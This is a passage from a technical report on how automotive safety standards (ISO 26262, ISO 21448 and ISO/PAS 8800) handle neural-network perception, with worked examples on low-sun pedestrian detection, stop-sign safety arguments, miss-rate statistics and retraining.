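Pai offers a compromise for the aircraft system that looks for no-entry signs. The fault tree, a diagram of how lower-level events combine into a dangerous one, has separate entries for random hardware failures and for insufficient performance of the network. The network therefore has its own limit on the probability of failure without being treated as hardware that wears out. This seems more accurate than classing its errors as either random hardware failures or systematic faults.

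Some cases are hard to classify even by cause. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) assigns hardware, calibration and software faults mainly to ISO 26262, and environmental effects such as scattering in fog to ISO 21448. But a cracked lens can let in moisture that condenses, which involves both standards. A sensor that drifts out of calibration with age could fall under either, depending on the safety analysis.

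### When the rating is QM

Abbaspour and colleagues at the chip maker Qualcomm say that developers often exclude AI components from rigorous safety evaluation because they have a low rating, QM. Their example is a driver-assistance feature that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways while remaining responsible for the driving. Perception software helps the feature decide whether the car is on a suitable road.

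The hazard arises on a road that is close to a motorway and looks like one. The software wrongly places the car on the motorway, so the feature becomes available. The driver activates it and lets go of the wheel, and the car follows a wrongly computed path out of its lane and into another vehicle or object. The ISO 26262 analysis rates this S2, E2 and C2, which sum to 6 and give a result of QM. The explanation given is that the driver is responsible for activating the feature only where it is safe.

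The analysis under ISO 21448, which covers hazards that arise without a fault, gives the same severity (S2) and controllability (C2) ratings but has no exposure rating to offset them. Because both ratings are above zero, Abbaspour and colleagues conclude that the developer must assess the residual risk. They trace the hazard to a possible learning problem in the network. They recommend a full ISO 21448 assessment for every AI perception component, whatever its ASIL, followed by the ISO/PAS 8800 process for AI if the assessment finds a hazard.

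The QM rating is debatable. One more point on any of the three scales would have made it ASIL A, and Abbaspour and colleagues acknowledge that drivers may not know which conditions the feature needs, so C2 seems to overstate how well drivers could control the hazard. But ASIL A would mainly have required more rigorous software development, which would not necessarily reveal that the network confuses two kinds of road. The case for a separate assessment therefore holds even if the rating was too low.

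The example is less convincing as evidence of how large the problem is, because Abbaspour and colleagues assume rather than measure that the residual risk exceeds the acceptable level. They derive sample requirements, including at least 99% correct classification of whether the car is on a suitable road and at most one false classification in ten hours. These two requirements cannot both refer to single outputs, because the software has to compute a confidence score at least five times a second, or 180,000 times in ten hours, and a 1% error rate would allow 1,800 errors.

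Their sample target for the whole function is at most one undesired event per million kilometres. At 100 km/h, one false classification in ten hours is one per thousand kilometres, so meeting the target requires that no more than one in a thousand lead to such an event. Drivers would have to catch the other 999, and the QM rating already rested on the assumption that they would.

### Where the third edition stands

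ISO is revising the whole ISO 26262 series. The comment period on a second working draft of Part 9, which covers safety analyses, closed in March 2026 (ISO, *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 9*, 2026). On 14 October 2026, ISO opened ballots on drafts of Part 8, which covers supporting processes, and Part 10, which contains the guidelines. Both ballots close in early January 2027. The 2018 edition applies until the new one appears, and ISO confirmed its Part 6 as current in 2024.

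Ward expected publication in the fourth quarter of 2027. In July 2026, Omnex's *Automotive Standards Update* (2026) predicted the draft ballot for late 2027 and publication for the second quarter of 2028. The first ballots opened about a year earlier than it predicted, so publication in 2027 looks plausible again.

The new edition of ISO 26262 will probably cover machine learning in more detail. At the start of the revision, UL's *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024) predicted that it would tailor Part 6 to machine learning, extend an annex on configuration and add guidance on training data. Omnex still listed the validation of machine learning among the gaps for the committees to address. But the draft of ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 10* (2026) still excludes the nominal performance of electronic systems, so a network that misses a pedestrian without any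 fault would still fall under ISO 21448.

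## How does ISO 21448 deal with performance limitations?

ISO 21448 is the standard for vehicle functions that can endanger people even when they work as built. Its goal is the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), which means the absence of unreasonable risk from gaps in a function's specification or limits on its performance. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), the current edition, mentions machine learning in its introduction and includes the insufficiencies of AI algorithms in its scope.

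ISO concedes that these insufficiencies could be considered systematic faults, but it keeps ISO 21448 separate from ISO 26262 because the countermeasures differ. ISO 26262 addresses deviations from an intended function that is assumed to be safe, while ISO 21448 addresses the safety of the intended function itself.

### What the standard covers

The standard applies to functions that need an accurate picture of the surroundings to be safe and that build this picture from complex sensors and algorithms. That includes emergency braking and every level of driving automation, from level 1 (help with steering or speed) to level 5 (driving anywhere without a human). It leaves out established functions such as airbags and stability control. It also excludes:

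- faults that fall under ISO 26262;
- cybersecurity threats, which have their own standard, ISO/SAE 21434;
- hazards that come directly from the technology, such as eye damage from a lidar beam;
- deliberate abuse of a function.

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2021), the draft that preceded the current edition, gives an example of abuse in which a driver uses a substitute hand to fool the sensor that checks for hands on the wheel. Unlike abuse, foreseeable misuse is in scope. For example, a driver may switch on a motorway function in a city, where the car then ignores a stop sign, or may fall asleep while supervising a hands-free system. Misuse and abuse are hard to separate in practice, because a trick that thousands of drivers use is also foreseeable.

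### From triggering condition to harm

ISO (2022) describes a chain of causes that starts with one of two kinds of functional insufficiency. The first is a gap in the specification, such as the omission of an uncommon road sign. In the second, called a performance insufficiency, an element is built correctly but does not perform well enough, for example because a sensor's range is too short.

An insufficiency has no effect until a specific condition of the driving scenario, called a triggering condition, activates it. The affected element then produces a wrong output, which alone or together with other wrong outputs leads to hazardous behaviour of the whole vehicle. Harm follows only if someone is in a position to be hurt and nobody brings the situation under control in time.

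Two earlier cases fit this chain fairly well, though the classification of the flood case is less certain.

| Link in the chain | Mazda and reflective strips | Waymo car and flooded road |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Triggering condition | Pedestrian in black with reflective strips, at night | Deep water across the road |
| Functional insufficiency | The system does not respond to such a person (performance) | The driving rules let the car enter water it has detected (probably specification) |
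| Hazardous behaviour | The car does not slow down | The car drives into the water |
| What harm also requires | Neither the driver nor the pedestrian reacts in time | Someone is on board and cannot get out safely |

Putze, Westhofen and colleagues (2023) point out in *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* that the standard counts injury to people as harm, but not damage to property. The empty Waymo car harmed no passenger, but its behaviour was still hazardous because the next car on that road might have carried one.

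ISO 21448 distinguishes insufficiencies that lead directly to hazardous behaviour from those that do so only in combination with insufficiencies elsewhere. If only a camera can trigger the brakes, an insufficiency that makes it miss a pedestrian is of the first kind. If a radar can also trigger them, both sensors would have to miss the pedestrian. The definition allows for a single triggering condition that activates both insufficiencies, in which case the second sensor adds much less protection than it seems to.

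The definitions are weakest on "hazardous behaviour". Putze and colleagues found that neither ISO 21448 nor ISO 26262 defines the term, although the definitions of hazard, triggering condition and functional insufficiency all depend on it, so defining it from those terms would be circular. They suggest starting from harm, with a hazard as a potential source of harm and hazardous behaviour as behaviour that can lead to a hazard. The lack of a definition hardly matters when a car drives into a pedestrian without braking, but when a car brakes half a second late, engineers need a threshold to decide whether the delay counts as hazardous.

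### Four kinds of scenario

ISO 21448 sorts driving scenarios by whether the developer knows about them and whether the car behaves hazardously in them.

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Known | Area 1: tests confirm that the behaviour is safe | Area 2: the developer improves or restricts the function and tests it again |
| Unknown | Area 4: nothing happens until someone finds the scenario, which then joins Area 1 | Area 3: the developer searches for such scenarios and estimates the risk from those not found |

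Under ISO 21448, the developer has to prove that the function behaves safely in known scenarios and that the chance of meeting further unsafe ones is low enough, according to *Evolving Landscapes of Collaborative Testing for ADAS & AD*, a report from ASAM, an industry association that develops testing standards.

When engineers discover that their car misses pedestrians in fog, the risk falls only once they improve or restrict the function. A fix can also make a safe scenario hazardous, as the retraining of the small YOLOv12 detector suggests. A developer who retests only the weakness the fix targeted can therefore add scenarios to Area 3 without knowing it.

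Nobody can directly measure the size of Area 3, which also depends on how finely engineers describe scenarios. "Pedestrian in fog" may look safe after a dozen successful tests, while "pedestrian in a grey coat in fog in front of a concrete wall" remains unknown and hazardous. The four conditions behind Waymo's utility pole collision were probably familiar individually but new in combination.

### Low sun, clause by clause

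Clauses 5 to 13 of ISO 21448 set out the process. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) summarises it. A hypothetical car whose emergency braking relies on one forward camera shows how the clauses fit together. The car is heading west on a winter afternoon when a pedestrian crosses in front of the low sun. Glare washes out the image, so the network classifies the road as empty and the car does not brake.

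The work starts with specification and design (clause 5). Engineers write down what the function should do, such as braking for pedestrians at up to 60 km/h by day and night. They also describe the sensors, the architecture, the optical properties of the windscreen and any known limits, such as the effect of glare on cameras.

Next, the engineers list the hazardous behaviours of the whole car and judge how each could harm people (clause 6). The standard has no ASILs and scores severity and controllability only as zero or above zero. A behaviour needs no further work if every hazard it can cause scores zero on at least one of them. Severity is above zero for a pedestrian hit at 50 km/h. A developer would struggle to justify a zero for controllability by arguing that the driver can always brake, because the sun that blinds the camera also shines in the driver's eyes and makes the driver less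 reliable.

The missed pedestrian therefore requires an acceptance criterion, which defines the absence of unreasonable risk at the vehicle level. ISO 21448 permits several competing principles for setting one, including that a new system should be at least as safe as comparable existing ones. In its example for emergency braking, which concerns the opposite error, unintended braking must be no more frequent than the rear-end collisions that human drivers cause. Betschinske and colleagues consider this strict because most unintended braking does not end in a collision, but generous because emergency braking cannot prevent every rear-end collision.

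In this model of the process, engineers repeat the later steps separately for each hazardous behaviour, which could hide a trade-off between behaviours. Lowering the network's confidence threshold would probably help it find the pedestrian in the glare, but it would also produce more phantom pedestrians and therefore more unintended braking. Engineers need to check the same version of the software against both criteria.

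Under Clause 7, engineers use expert knowledge and structured analysis to look for insufficiencies and the conditions that activate them. For the invented car, they might find that misses begin when the sun is within a certain angle of the camera's axis, that a wet road makes them worse, and that the training data contains few backlit pedestrians. There is still no mature method for finding such conditions systematically, according to Wan (2025), in *Developing a Tool-Assisted Approach for Triggering Condition Analysis with ISO 21448 Compliance*, a thesis at the Technical University of Munich.

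The engineers then judge whether the car's response to these conditions is acceptable. In the test that Putze and colleagues describe, the residual risk must be below the acceptance criterion, and no known scenario may pose an unreasonable risk to specific road users. The second requirement is especially useful for errors that cluster. If the car's detection failures mainly involve children who cross towards a school with the winter sunrise behind them, the risk averaged over all roads and hours might meet the criterion, but the car would still fail the second requirement.

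If it fails, the developer changes the function (clause 8). The developer can improve the system with a camera that handles glare better, more backlit training images or an added radar. The developer can also restrict the function or hand authority back to the driver. For example, the car could work out the sun's position from the time and its heading, then warn the driver that emergency braking is unavailable. This is a weak remedy for an emergency brake, because the driver continues along the same road with less help. The same restriction would be much more effective for a driverless car, since the operator could keep it off that road at that hour. The developer then adds the chosen change to the specification and repeats the analysis from clause 5.

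Once the design looks good enough, the developer plans the tests (clause 9). For each method, the developer sets a validation target, a value used to argue that the acceptance criterion is met. For low sun, the target might be no missed braking in a set number of approaches towards a mannequin with the sun behind it. The clause doesn't specify this number, so the developer has to determine it statistically and justify the choice.

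Clause 10 covers testing in known scenarios, first of the separate parts and then of the whole car. Engineers can run recordings of backlit pedestrians through the network, feed the planner an object list with the pedestrian missing, and measure how quickly the brakes respond. They then drive the whole car towards a mannequin at sunset. Testing the parts separately helps locate the cause of a collision, which the track tests of the Mazda could not do.

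Clause 11 covers unknown scenarios, which developers look for through exploratory driving on public roads and long fleet tests. Test drivers might discover, for example, that sunlight flickering through a row of trees makes the tracker drop pedestrians. That scenario is then known, and the developer has to analyse it like the others. The developer also has the harder task of arguing, from a limited number of kilometres, that the scenarios still undiscovered add little risk.

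Before release, reviewers examine the results of all these activities and the argument built on them, then recommend for or against releasing the function (clause 12). After release, the developer monitors cars in the field (clause 13) and checks, among other things, whether the estimate of residual risk was accurate. Missed pedestrians are hard to monitor because a car that never detected someone has no event to record. The developer may have to rely on crash reports, hard braking by drivers, or objects that the network detects suspiciously late. If these cluster on westbound roads in the late afternoon, the earlier steps did not eliminate the low-sun problem.

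### A process without a number

A developer could complete all nine clauses of ISO 21448 without calculating a risk. Putze and colleagues found that the mandatory "shall" statements appear only in each clause's short list of objectives, and that clauses 6, 7 and 9 never require the developer to quantify anything. ISO 26262 at least sets failure rates for hardware. Civil aviation goes further, limiting failure conditions classed as catastrophic to 10⁻⁹ per hour.

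There are good reasons not to set one numerical limit for every vehicle. The standard covers both emergency braking systems with a driver as backup and robotaxis with no driver, and missing the same pedestrian has different consequences in each. ISO notes that validation targets depend on the market and the operational scenarios, which agrees with Pai's formula. A limit written in 2022 would also have had to anticipate functions that did not exist yet.

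The main objection to letting developers choose the acceptance criterion is that they also have to meet it, which gives them an incentive to choose a lenient one. Two companies can both claim conformity while accepting very different risks. Governments also rely on the standard. Putze and colleagues report that UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping, requires assessors to be competent in ISO 21448. German rules for autonomous vehicles treat compliance with it as sufficient for a state-of-the-art safety assessment. Because the standard sets no numerical limit, regulators that rely on it still have to judge whether the developer's limit is acceptable.

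Leaving a criterion's value to the developer seems right, but letting the developer of a driverless car set no value is harder to defend. The principles ISO offers for setting a criterion are mostly quantitative, and a limit on injuries per hour is meaningful only if someone estimates that rate.

Putze and colleagues also criticise clause 6 for leaving out exposure and for reducing severity and controllability to yes or no. They consider this a step back from ISO 26262 and find no rationale for it. Leaving out exposure does have a clear advantage for learned perception, because rating a hazard as rare early on can end the analysis too soon, as in Qualcomm's motorway example. But a yes-or-no severity rating treats a scratch and a fatal crash alike, so the method is poor at setting priorities. Developers may use exposure later, in clause 9, to reduce the amount of testing.

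### One object rate and one miss rate

Where ISO 21448 does offer statistics, they are in annexes that give guidance only. Clause C.6.3.2 shows how to split a collision rate into two factors that are easier to measure:

$$\text{collisions per km} = \text{objects per km} \times \Pr(\text{object missed until too late})$$

ISO adopted the method from *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis* (2020). In the paper's example, a car that encounters fewer than one stationary object per 100 km and misses fewer than one in a thousand of them has fewer than one collision per 100,000 km. The uncertainties add, so if each of the two limits holds with 97.5% confidence, the resulting limit on collisions holds with at least 95% confidence.

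This requires much less driving, because objects and detections are far more common than collisions. But the example uses one object rate and one miss rate, as if the car's environment never changed. The invented figures below show the result if 5% of the distance is instead driven in low sun, at an hour when commuters queue and stationary cars are more common.

| | Low sun | Other times | Average over distance |
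| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Share of distance | 5% | 95% | |
| Stationary objects per km | 0.05 | 0.0079 | 0.01 |
| Chance of missing an object | 0.01 | 0.0005 | just under 0.001 |
| Collisions per km | 5 × 10⁻⁴ | 4 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.9 × 10⁻⁵ |

Multiplying the two averages gives just under 10⁻⁵ collisions per km, so the car appears to meet the target. The true rate is almost three times as high, because the objects are most common where the detector is worst. The formula is sound if the developer averages the miss rate over the objects that cars actually meet, which here gives about 0.003. Testers who place objects evenly along the route will get 0.001. Calculating the rate separately for each condition avoids the problem, but only for conditions that someone has thought of.

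The miss rate may also have been measured on an earlier generation of the product, and Betschinske and colleagues warn that there is no established method for adjusting such probabilities.

Another example, in Annex C.2, has a related weakness. It calculates an acceptable rate of hazardous behaviour by dividing an acceptable rate of harm by the probabilities that the behaviour occurs in a dangerous situation, that nobody controls the situation, and that the injury is severe. The probability that nobody controls the situation is the same whatever triggered the behaviour. It should be higher in low sun, because a dazzled driver is less likely to brake.

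Putze and colleagues propose a bound that keeps track of the trigger:

$$\Pr(H) \le \sum_{T,B,E} \Pr(T)\,\Pr(B \mid T)\,\Pr(E \mid B,T)\,\Pr(H \mid E,B,T)$$

Here $T$ is a triggering condition, $B$ a hazardous behaviour, $E$ a hazardous event and $H$ the harm. Each combination has its own term, so low sun can have both a high miss rate and a low chance that the driver steps in. They add that most of these probabilities depend on the car itself, since even its choice of route changes what it encounters. The bound is more realistic than the simple product but takes much more work, because every term needs its own evidence. It also assumes that the developer has identified every combination that can lead to the harm, so it does not cover Area 3.

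### How long an error lasts

The basic causal chain links a wrong output to hazardous behaviour without specifying how long the output must be wrong. In an example from Salvi and colleagues, a car approaching a stopped vehicle stops tracking it after nine consecutive missed detections, and they calculate that five more lead to a crash. A single miss is classed as an output insufficiency, as is the run of fourteen, although only the run is dangerous.

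A short calculation for the low-sun car shows how sharp the boundary can be. At 50 km/h, the car must start braking 32 m away to stop just short of a pedestrian at a gentle 3 m/s². If the network misses the pedestrian at first, the car can brake harder, at up to 8 m/s², and stop within 12 m. It can therefore start braking up to 20 m, or about 1.4 seconds, late and still stop in time.

| Length of the initial gap in detection | Speed at impact |
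| --- | --- |
| 1.4 s | no collision |
| 1.6 s | 21 km/h |
| 2.0 s | 40 km/h |

The figures ignore the delay before the brakes act, and including it would shorten the acceptable gap. A shorter gap can also cause a collision if it begins later in the approach, though usually at a lower speed. Still, lengthening the gap by a few tenths of a second is enough to turn a safe stop into a collision that causes serious injury.

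A refinement proposed in 2024 adds timing to the causal chain by describing hazardous errors as sequences. It groups these sequences into patterns, such as all approaches to an obstacle in which the detector misses it for more than a given total time. Engineers start from the harm, work out how much lost braking would cause it, and trace this back through the planner and tracker to the pattern of misses that could produce it. The requirement for the network then limits how often that pattern may occur, which reflects what a pedestrian experiences much more closely than a per-frame detection rate does.

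The method needs a model of the car, its planner and each type of scenario, and the limit changes whenever the planner does. To keep the mathematics manageable, it counts some harmless sequences as dangerous, which is safe but can make the requirement stricter than necessary. It does not show how often long gaps occur in low sun, which can only be measured under that condition. It still looks sound as a repair to the causal chain, because developers must state which errors matter before they count them.

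### From the 2019 specification to the second edition

Work on ISO 21448 began in 2016. The first published version, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2019), was a publicly available specification, a preliminary form of standard. It was meant mainly for emergency systems and for automation levels 1 and 2, where a human still supervises, and said that higher levels might need additional measures. Only its objectives were binding, so a company could claim compliance by listing them and arguing that it had achieved each one.

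What the 2019 text called a "triggering event" is now a "triggering condition", and a "performance limitation" is now a "performance insufficiency". The first change matters because low sun or fog is a state that can last for an hour, which "event" describes poorly.

ISO put a full draft to the vote from January to April 2021 and published the standard in June 2022. The published standard extended the scope to all levels of automation, reworked the definitions to clarify how hazards arise, and added clause 13 on operation. The 2021 draft labelled its test clauses as covering known and unknown hazardous scenarios, but the 2022 titles omit the word "hazardous". The newer titles are more accurate because engineers often cannot tell whether a known scenario is hazardous until they have tested it.

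ISO began revising *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* on 14 October 2025, in the working group that also handles functional safety. The second edition reached the working draft stage on 3 July 2026. Its published scope is still identical to the 2022 edition's, which is unsurprising this early, so readers cannot tell from it whether the clauses or the statistical examples will change. The 2022 edition applies until the new one replaces it.

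## What must a safety argument for a learned component contain?

ISO 21448 deals with whole vehicle functions, whether or not they contain a neural network. ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, deals with the network itself. ISO published it in December 2024 as a publicly available specification, the preliminary form that ISO 21448 also took at first, and already lists it as due for revision.

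ISO/PAS 8800 sets few detailed requirements. ISO says that AI in vehicles has too many uses, and changes too quickly, for one set of rules on reaching an acceptably low risk. Each project must therefore argue, with evidence, that its AI is safe enough. ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 still cover hazard analysis. ISO/PAS 8800 also covers AI that ISO 21448 leaves out because the AI doesn't need to perceive the vehicle's surroundings. For example, *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) applies it, together with ISO 26262, to a model that estimates a battery's charge.

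### Three sources of risk

The scope of ISO/PAS 8800 names three sources of risk in an AI element. The examples below are invented.

| Source of risk | Example in a network that finds traffic signs | Rules it builds on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Output insufficiency | The network misses stop signs in fog, although everything runs as built | ISO 21448 |
| Systematic error | A bug in the software that runs the network shifts every detection to the left | ISO 26262 |
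| Random hardware error | A failing memory cell changes one of the network's weights | ISO 26262 |

ISO/PAS 8800 uses "systematic error" more narrowly than the broad sense of "systematic failure". A network that misses stop signs whenever there is fog fails systematically in the broad sense, but under the standard it has an output insufficiency. A supplier could therefore truthfully report that it has removed all known systematic errors from such a network.

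Hawkins (2025) paraphrases many of the requirements of ISO/PAS 8800 in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*. In the "AI safety lifecycle", developers receive safety requirements from the team responsible for the surrounding system and refine them into requirements for the AI. They then choose a design, prepare data, train the network, test it alone and in the system, and monitor it in use. Abbaspour and colleagues begin the safety argument at the start of this cycle, alongside the requirements, and weaknesses discovered in operation lead to new requirements.

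The developers must also tell the team responsible for the surrounding system if the AI does not fully meet its requirements, or meets them on only part of the range of inputs it is supposed to handle. This may be the document's most useful rule for errors that cluster, because the other team can then make the car slow down in fog or keep it off the road. For the rule to work, the requirement has to apply to each condition separately. A network that has to find 95% of signs on average can miss every sign in dense fog and still comply, so its developers would have nothing to report.

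### A stop sign, from the vehicle down to the data

In a paper for the British Standards Institution (BSI), Hawkins of the University of York works through an example safety argument for a camera network that finds stop signs for an automated vehicle. Each level of the argument supports the one above it.

| Level | Requirement in the example |
| --- | --- |
| Vehicle | No more than a permitted number of missed stop signs per 1,000 miles |
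| Perception | Detect a stop sign on the planned path in 95% of frames within 80 m, and place it within 1.2 m of its true position |
| Network | A mean average precision of at least 0.90 across the listed ranges of rain, fog, glare, light, obscured signs and damaged signs |
| Data | Representative images, accurate labels, equal numbers of each sign, and every viable combination of the listed conditions |

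Hawkins derives the permitted number of missed signs from an analysis under ISO 26262. An acceptance criterion under ISO 21448 would fit better, because the network can miss a sign without any fault.

Engineers convert a requirement for signs into one for frames by working out how many detections the decision software needs for each sign and how early the car must begin to brake. The resulting requirement, to detect signs in 95% of frames, is an average, so it doesn't limit how the misses are distributed. At 50 km/h and ten frames a second, a car covers the last 80 m before a sign in about 58 frames. If the misses are spread evenly, the network misses about three frames per sign and the car stops in time. If they are concentrated, the network can miss one sign in twenty in every frame. A car that passes 100 stop signs in 1,000 miles would then drive through five of them, even though the network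 meets the requirement.

The requirement on false detections is ambiguous. It could limit false stop signs to 1% of frames, or forbid only those the network reports with more than 99% confidence. At ten frames a second, even the 1% limit would allow 360 false stop signs an hour, so the tracker would have to remove nearly all of them.

Mean average precision, the measure used at the network level, is a score from 0 to 1. It combines how many signs the network finds, how many of its detections are real and how well its boxes fit. Hawkins says developers must justify that the chosen threshold satisfies all the perception requirements. A threshold of 0.90 is too low to guarantee that. Suppose all the test images show signs within 80 m, and a network draws perfect boxes around 90% of them, misses the rest and never reports a false sign. It scores 0.90 but fails the perception requirement of 95%.

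The data come from about 52,000 camera images of 43 types of sign on German roads, but the vehicle is meant for Britain. Staff remove signs that do not exist in Britain, but this does not add the British signs that do not exist in Germany. German signs also stand mostly on the right of the road and British ones on the left. The check that the two cameras have comparable performance and the same resolution would not reveal this difference in position.

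The developers train many candidate networks, starting from one used in an automated truck. They keep those that meet the network-level requirements on internal test images, then choose the one with the best trade-off between missed signs and false detections. They log the reasons for each decision.

People outside the development team assemble the verification images, which include difficult combinations such as fog, low light and a partly hidden sign. The testers also add artificial haze to images until the network's score falls below 0.90, and the chosen network passes up to a haze level of 0.5. That level is a setting in the image-processing model, so somebody has to establish what visibility in metres it represents. The stated aim is to match a competent human driver in fog, which requires measuring human drivers too. If the vehicle's operational design domain includes thicker fog than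 the network can handle, the developers have to report that limit.

Integrating a network into a larger system can change what its performance figures mean. In the example, an earlier step may reject images that are too dark or too noisy, so the network's score describes only the images that get through. A test of the whole system should count a rejected image as a miss unless the car responds to the rejection safely.

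Once the car is on the road, the operator has to check whether the safety argument still holds. *Coordinating Stakeholders in the Consideration of Performance Indicators and Respective Interface Requirements* (2026) describes safety performance indicators, which are measurements attached to individual claims in a safety case to test the assumptions behind those claims. For stop signs, a useful indicator would be how often cars pass each mapped sign without detecting it. Counting per sign would reveal a sign that every car misses, which a fleet-wide average would hide.

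### From "do not hit pedestrians" to a number

Unlike a stop sign, a pedestrian has no standard shape or fixed place. *What's Really Different with AI?* (2025) analyses a straight inner-city street where a pedestrian is about to step out from between two parked vehicles. A requirement for the network must specify how far away it has to detect this person, and that distance depends on the rest of the car.

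Suppose the tracker needs three detections in a row at ten frames a second, the brakes take another half second to act, and the car then slows at 8 m/s². The network has to start detecting the pedestrian at least 11 m away at 30 km/h, and at least 23 m away at 50 km/h. If parked vehicles hide the pedestrian until the car is 15 m away, no network can meet the requirement at 50 km/h, so the vehicle-level claim has to depend on the car driving more slowly.

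The best-known method for building an argument around a learned component is AMLAS, which Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues developed at York and set out in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021). Its six stages cover scope, safety requirements, data, learning, verification and deployment. Each stage ends with a template that developers fill in to produce part of the safety case. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), which applies AMLAS to emergency braking for pedestrians, counts 34 pieces of evidence in the full process. The BSI example closely follows the same pattern, but Hawkins worked on both it and AMLAS, so their agreement is not independent support for either.

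AMLAS begins its pedestrian example with a requirement that, 50 m from a crossing, the component identify people on or near the crossing in their correct position. It then refines this into several measurable requirements, including that bounding boxes be at most 10% larger than the pedestrian in any dimension and that the component identify the presence of people with an accuracy of at least 0.93.

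These are illustrations, but the accuracy figure shows how easily a measure can fail to serve its original purpose. Accuracy normally means the share of all answers that are correct, so if people appear in only 7% of the test frames, a network that never reports anyone has an accuracy of 0.93. Hawkins and colleagues themselves warn against relying on a single measure, and point out that errors have different consequences. For example, misreading a 40 mph sign as 70 mph is worse than misreading it as 30 mph.

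AMLAS explicitly assumes that the safety requirements given to the component are correct. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) criticises ISO/PAS 8800 for a similar assumption, that somebody has already broken the vehicle-level risk criterion down into error rates for the AI. The paper argues that nobody has done this for level 3 systems, which drive themselves but can ask the driver to take over. Pai likewise finds that earlier work on safety cases for machine learning leaves open how to derive these error rates.

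The safety case in *The missing link* by Salay and colleagues fills much of this gap. It starts from a limit on crashes caused by misperception and divides that limit among dangerous scenarios. For each scenario, it multiplies three quantities:

$$\text{crash rate} \le \Pr(\text{scenario}) \times \Pr(\text{dangerous misses} \mid \text{scenario}) \times \Pr(\text{crash} \mid \text{both})$$

The middle term is then split by conditions that affect perception, such as rain or a crowded street, and linked to single-frame miss rates, which engineers can measure on the network.

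In the worked example, a lidar detector has to find a stopped car ahead while its own vehicle travels at up to 40 km/h. The approach lasts at most 55 frames, and a crash requires the detector to miss the car in at least 14 of them. Salay and colleagues measured miss rates on recordings made in and around Karlsruhe in daylight and clear summer weather.

| | Ordinary scenes | Crowded scenes |
| --- | --- | --- |
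| Test frames | 1,479 | 67 |
| Measured miss rate per frame | 5.2% | 4.5% |
| Miss rate used, allowing for sampling error | 6.7% | 11.0% |
| Limit on the chance of 14 or more misses | 1.15 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.06 × 10⁻³ |

Crowded scenes make up roughly 4% of driving but contribute almost nine-tenths of the calculated risk, even though the detector did slightly better in them than in other scenes. Their contribution is so large because only 67 crowded frames were tested, which leaves the detector's performance there very uncertain. Testing more crowded scenes would therefore be the developer's cheapest improvement, but a single average over all frames would not have shown this.

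The final result is a crash probability of at most 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ per frame. At ten frames a second and 40 km/h, that bound allows one crash in about 5,000 km. The calculation is deliberately cautious, since it assumes a stopped car at every junction and a crash after every run of 14 misses. Even so, the example illustrates how to build the argument without showing that this detector is safe.

The calculation is not cautious enough in one respect, because it treats misses as independent from frame to frame. Salay and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption fails for unusual cars, since a detector that misses such a car once will probably keep missing it. If one in every thousand stopped cars went unrecognised in every frame, the chance of a dangerous run of misses would be at least 10⁻³ per approach, ten times the calculated limit, even though the miss rate per frame would hardly change.

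AMLAS and *The missing link* work best together. AMLAS gives much more guidance on data, training and deployment, which *The missing link* leaves to a separate argument about the component. *The missing link* provides the calculations that AMLAS assumes have been done elsewhere.

### Whether the data are complete

ISO/PAS 8800 requires a defined life cycle for each dataset. Developers must analyse the data for gaps that could violate a safety requirement, find the causes, and specify how to prevent the gaps or limit their effects. They must also be able to trace every requirement on the data back to a safety requirement for the AI. The BSI example applies four criteria that also appear in AMLAS: relevance, accuracy, balance and completeness.

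Completeness is the hardest to show. The example lists four levels each of rain, fog and glare, and three levels each of ambient light, obscuration and damage, which makes 1,728 combinations. The 52,000 images average about 1,200 for each of the 43 types of sign, so even if every stop-sign image showed a different combination, some combinations would be missing. Some combinations cannot occur on the road, but developers would need several images of each of the others, including rare ones such as dense fog with heavy rain and a damaged sign.

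The developers in the example find too few images of heavy rain and fill the gap with synthetic ones. They use simple mathematical models for fog and generative AI for glare and rain, and people check random samples. Synthetic rain can look right to the people checking it without misleading the network in the same way as real rain, so the developers also need some real images of heavy rain for comparison.

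Hüger (2026), in *Do Not Forget the Obvious*, proposes sorting pedestrian images into groups such as night, glare, motion blur, distant people and people partly hidden by vehicles. His prototype uses simple signals, such as average brightness for night and the height of a person's bounding box for distance. This takes much less work than labelling every condition by hand, and it would quickly reveal if a dataset had almost no night scenes. But the prototype identifies crowds by the number of people detected. If the detector misses most of a crowd, the image may not count as crowded, and the crowded group will look easier than it is.

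AMLAS defines completeness in terms of measurable features of the operating environment that developers have identified beforehand, so a dataset can be complete only relative to that list. It could cover every combination of weather, light and distance and still contain nobody in reflective strips, the clothing for which the Honda and the Mazda did not brake. Besides showing that the data cover the list, developers need separate evidence that the list itself is good enough.

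### Keeping the argument valid after retraining

Developers retrain perception networks often, and each new version puts some of the old evidence in doubt. ISO/PAS 8800 has a clause on retraining, revalidation, reapproval and redeployment. *The missing link* is designed to limit this work. The structure of its argument depends on the perception task, so after retraining, engineers repeat only the measurements of frame-level errors and recalculate the limits above them in the argument.

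This saves work, but it assumes the list of conditions still fits the new network. When Khoshkdahan and colleagues trained the small YOLOv12 detector further, its added misses for pedestrians seen from the side doubled. If the safety case had no separate entry for side views, repeating the old measurements would have averaged this new weakness with results from other views. Retraining can also change how long misses last, which would invalidate the formula that links misses in single frames to a dangerous run of misses.

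Interviews suggest that companies struggle even to keep the written requirements up to date. For *Requirements Debt in AI-Enabled Perception Systems Development*, Saeeda and Abraham (2026) interviewed 13 practitioners and three researchers, mostly from the Swedish car industry, for about an hour each between March and June 2025. They sorted more than 800 passages from the transcripts into themes. They report 13 companies, but their list of participants names 11, with Volvo and Zenseact appearing twice.

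Three of the problems they describe would directly weaken a safety case:

- "semantic drift", in which the written requirements no longer match what the retrained network does;
- a backlog of validation, because software updates arrive faster than engineers can test them;
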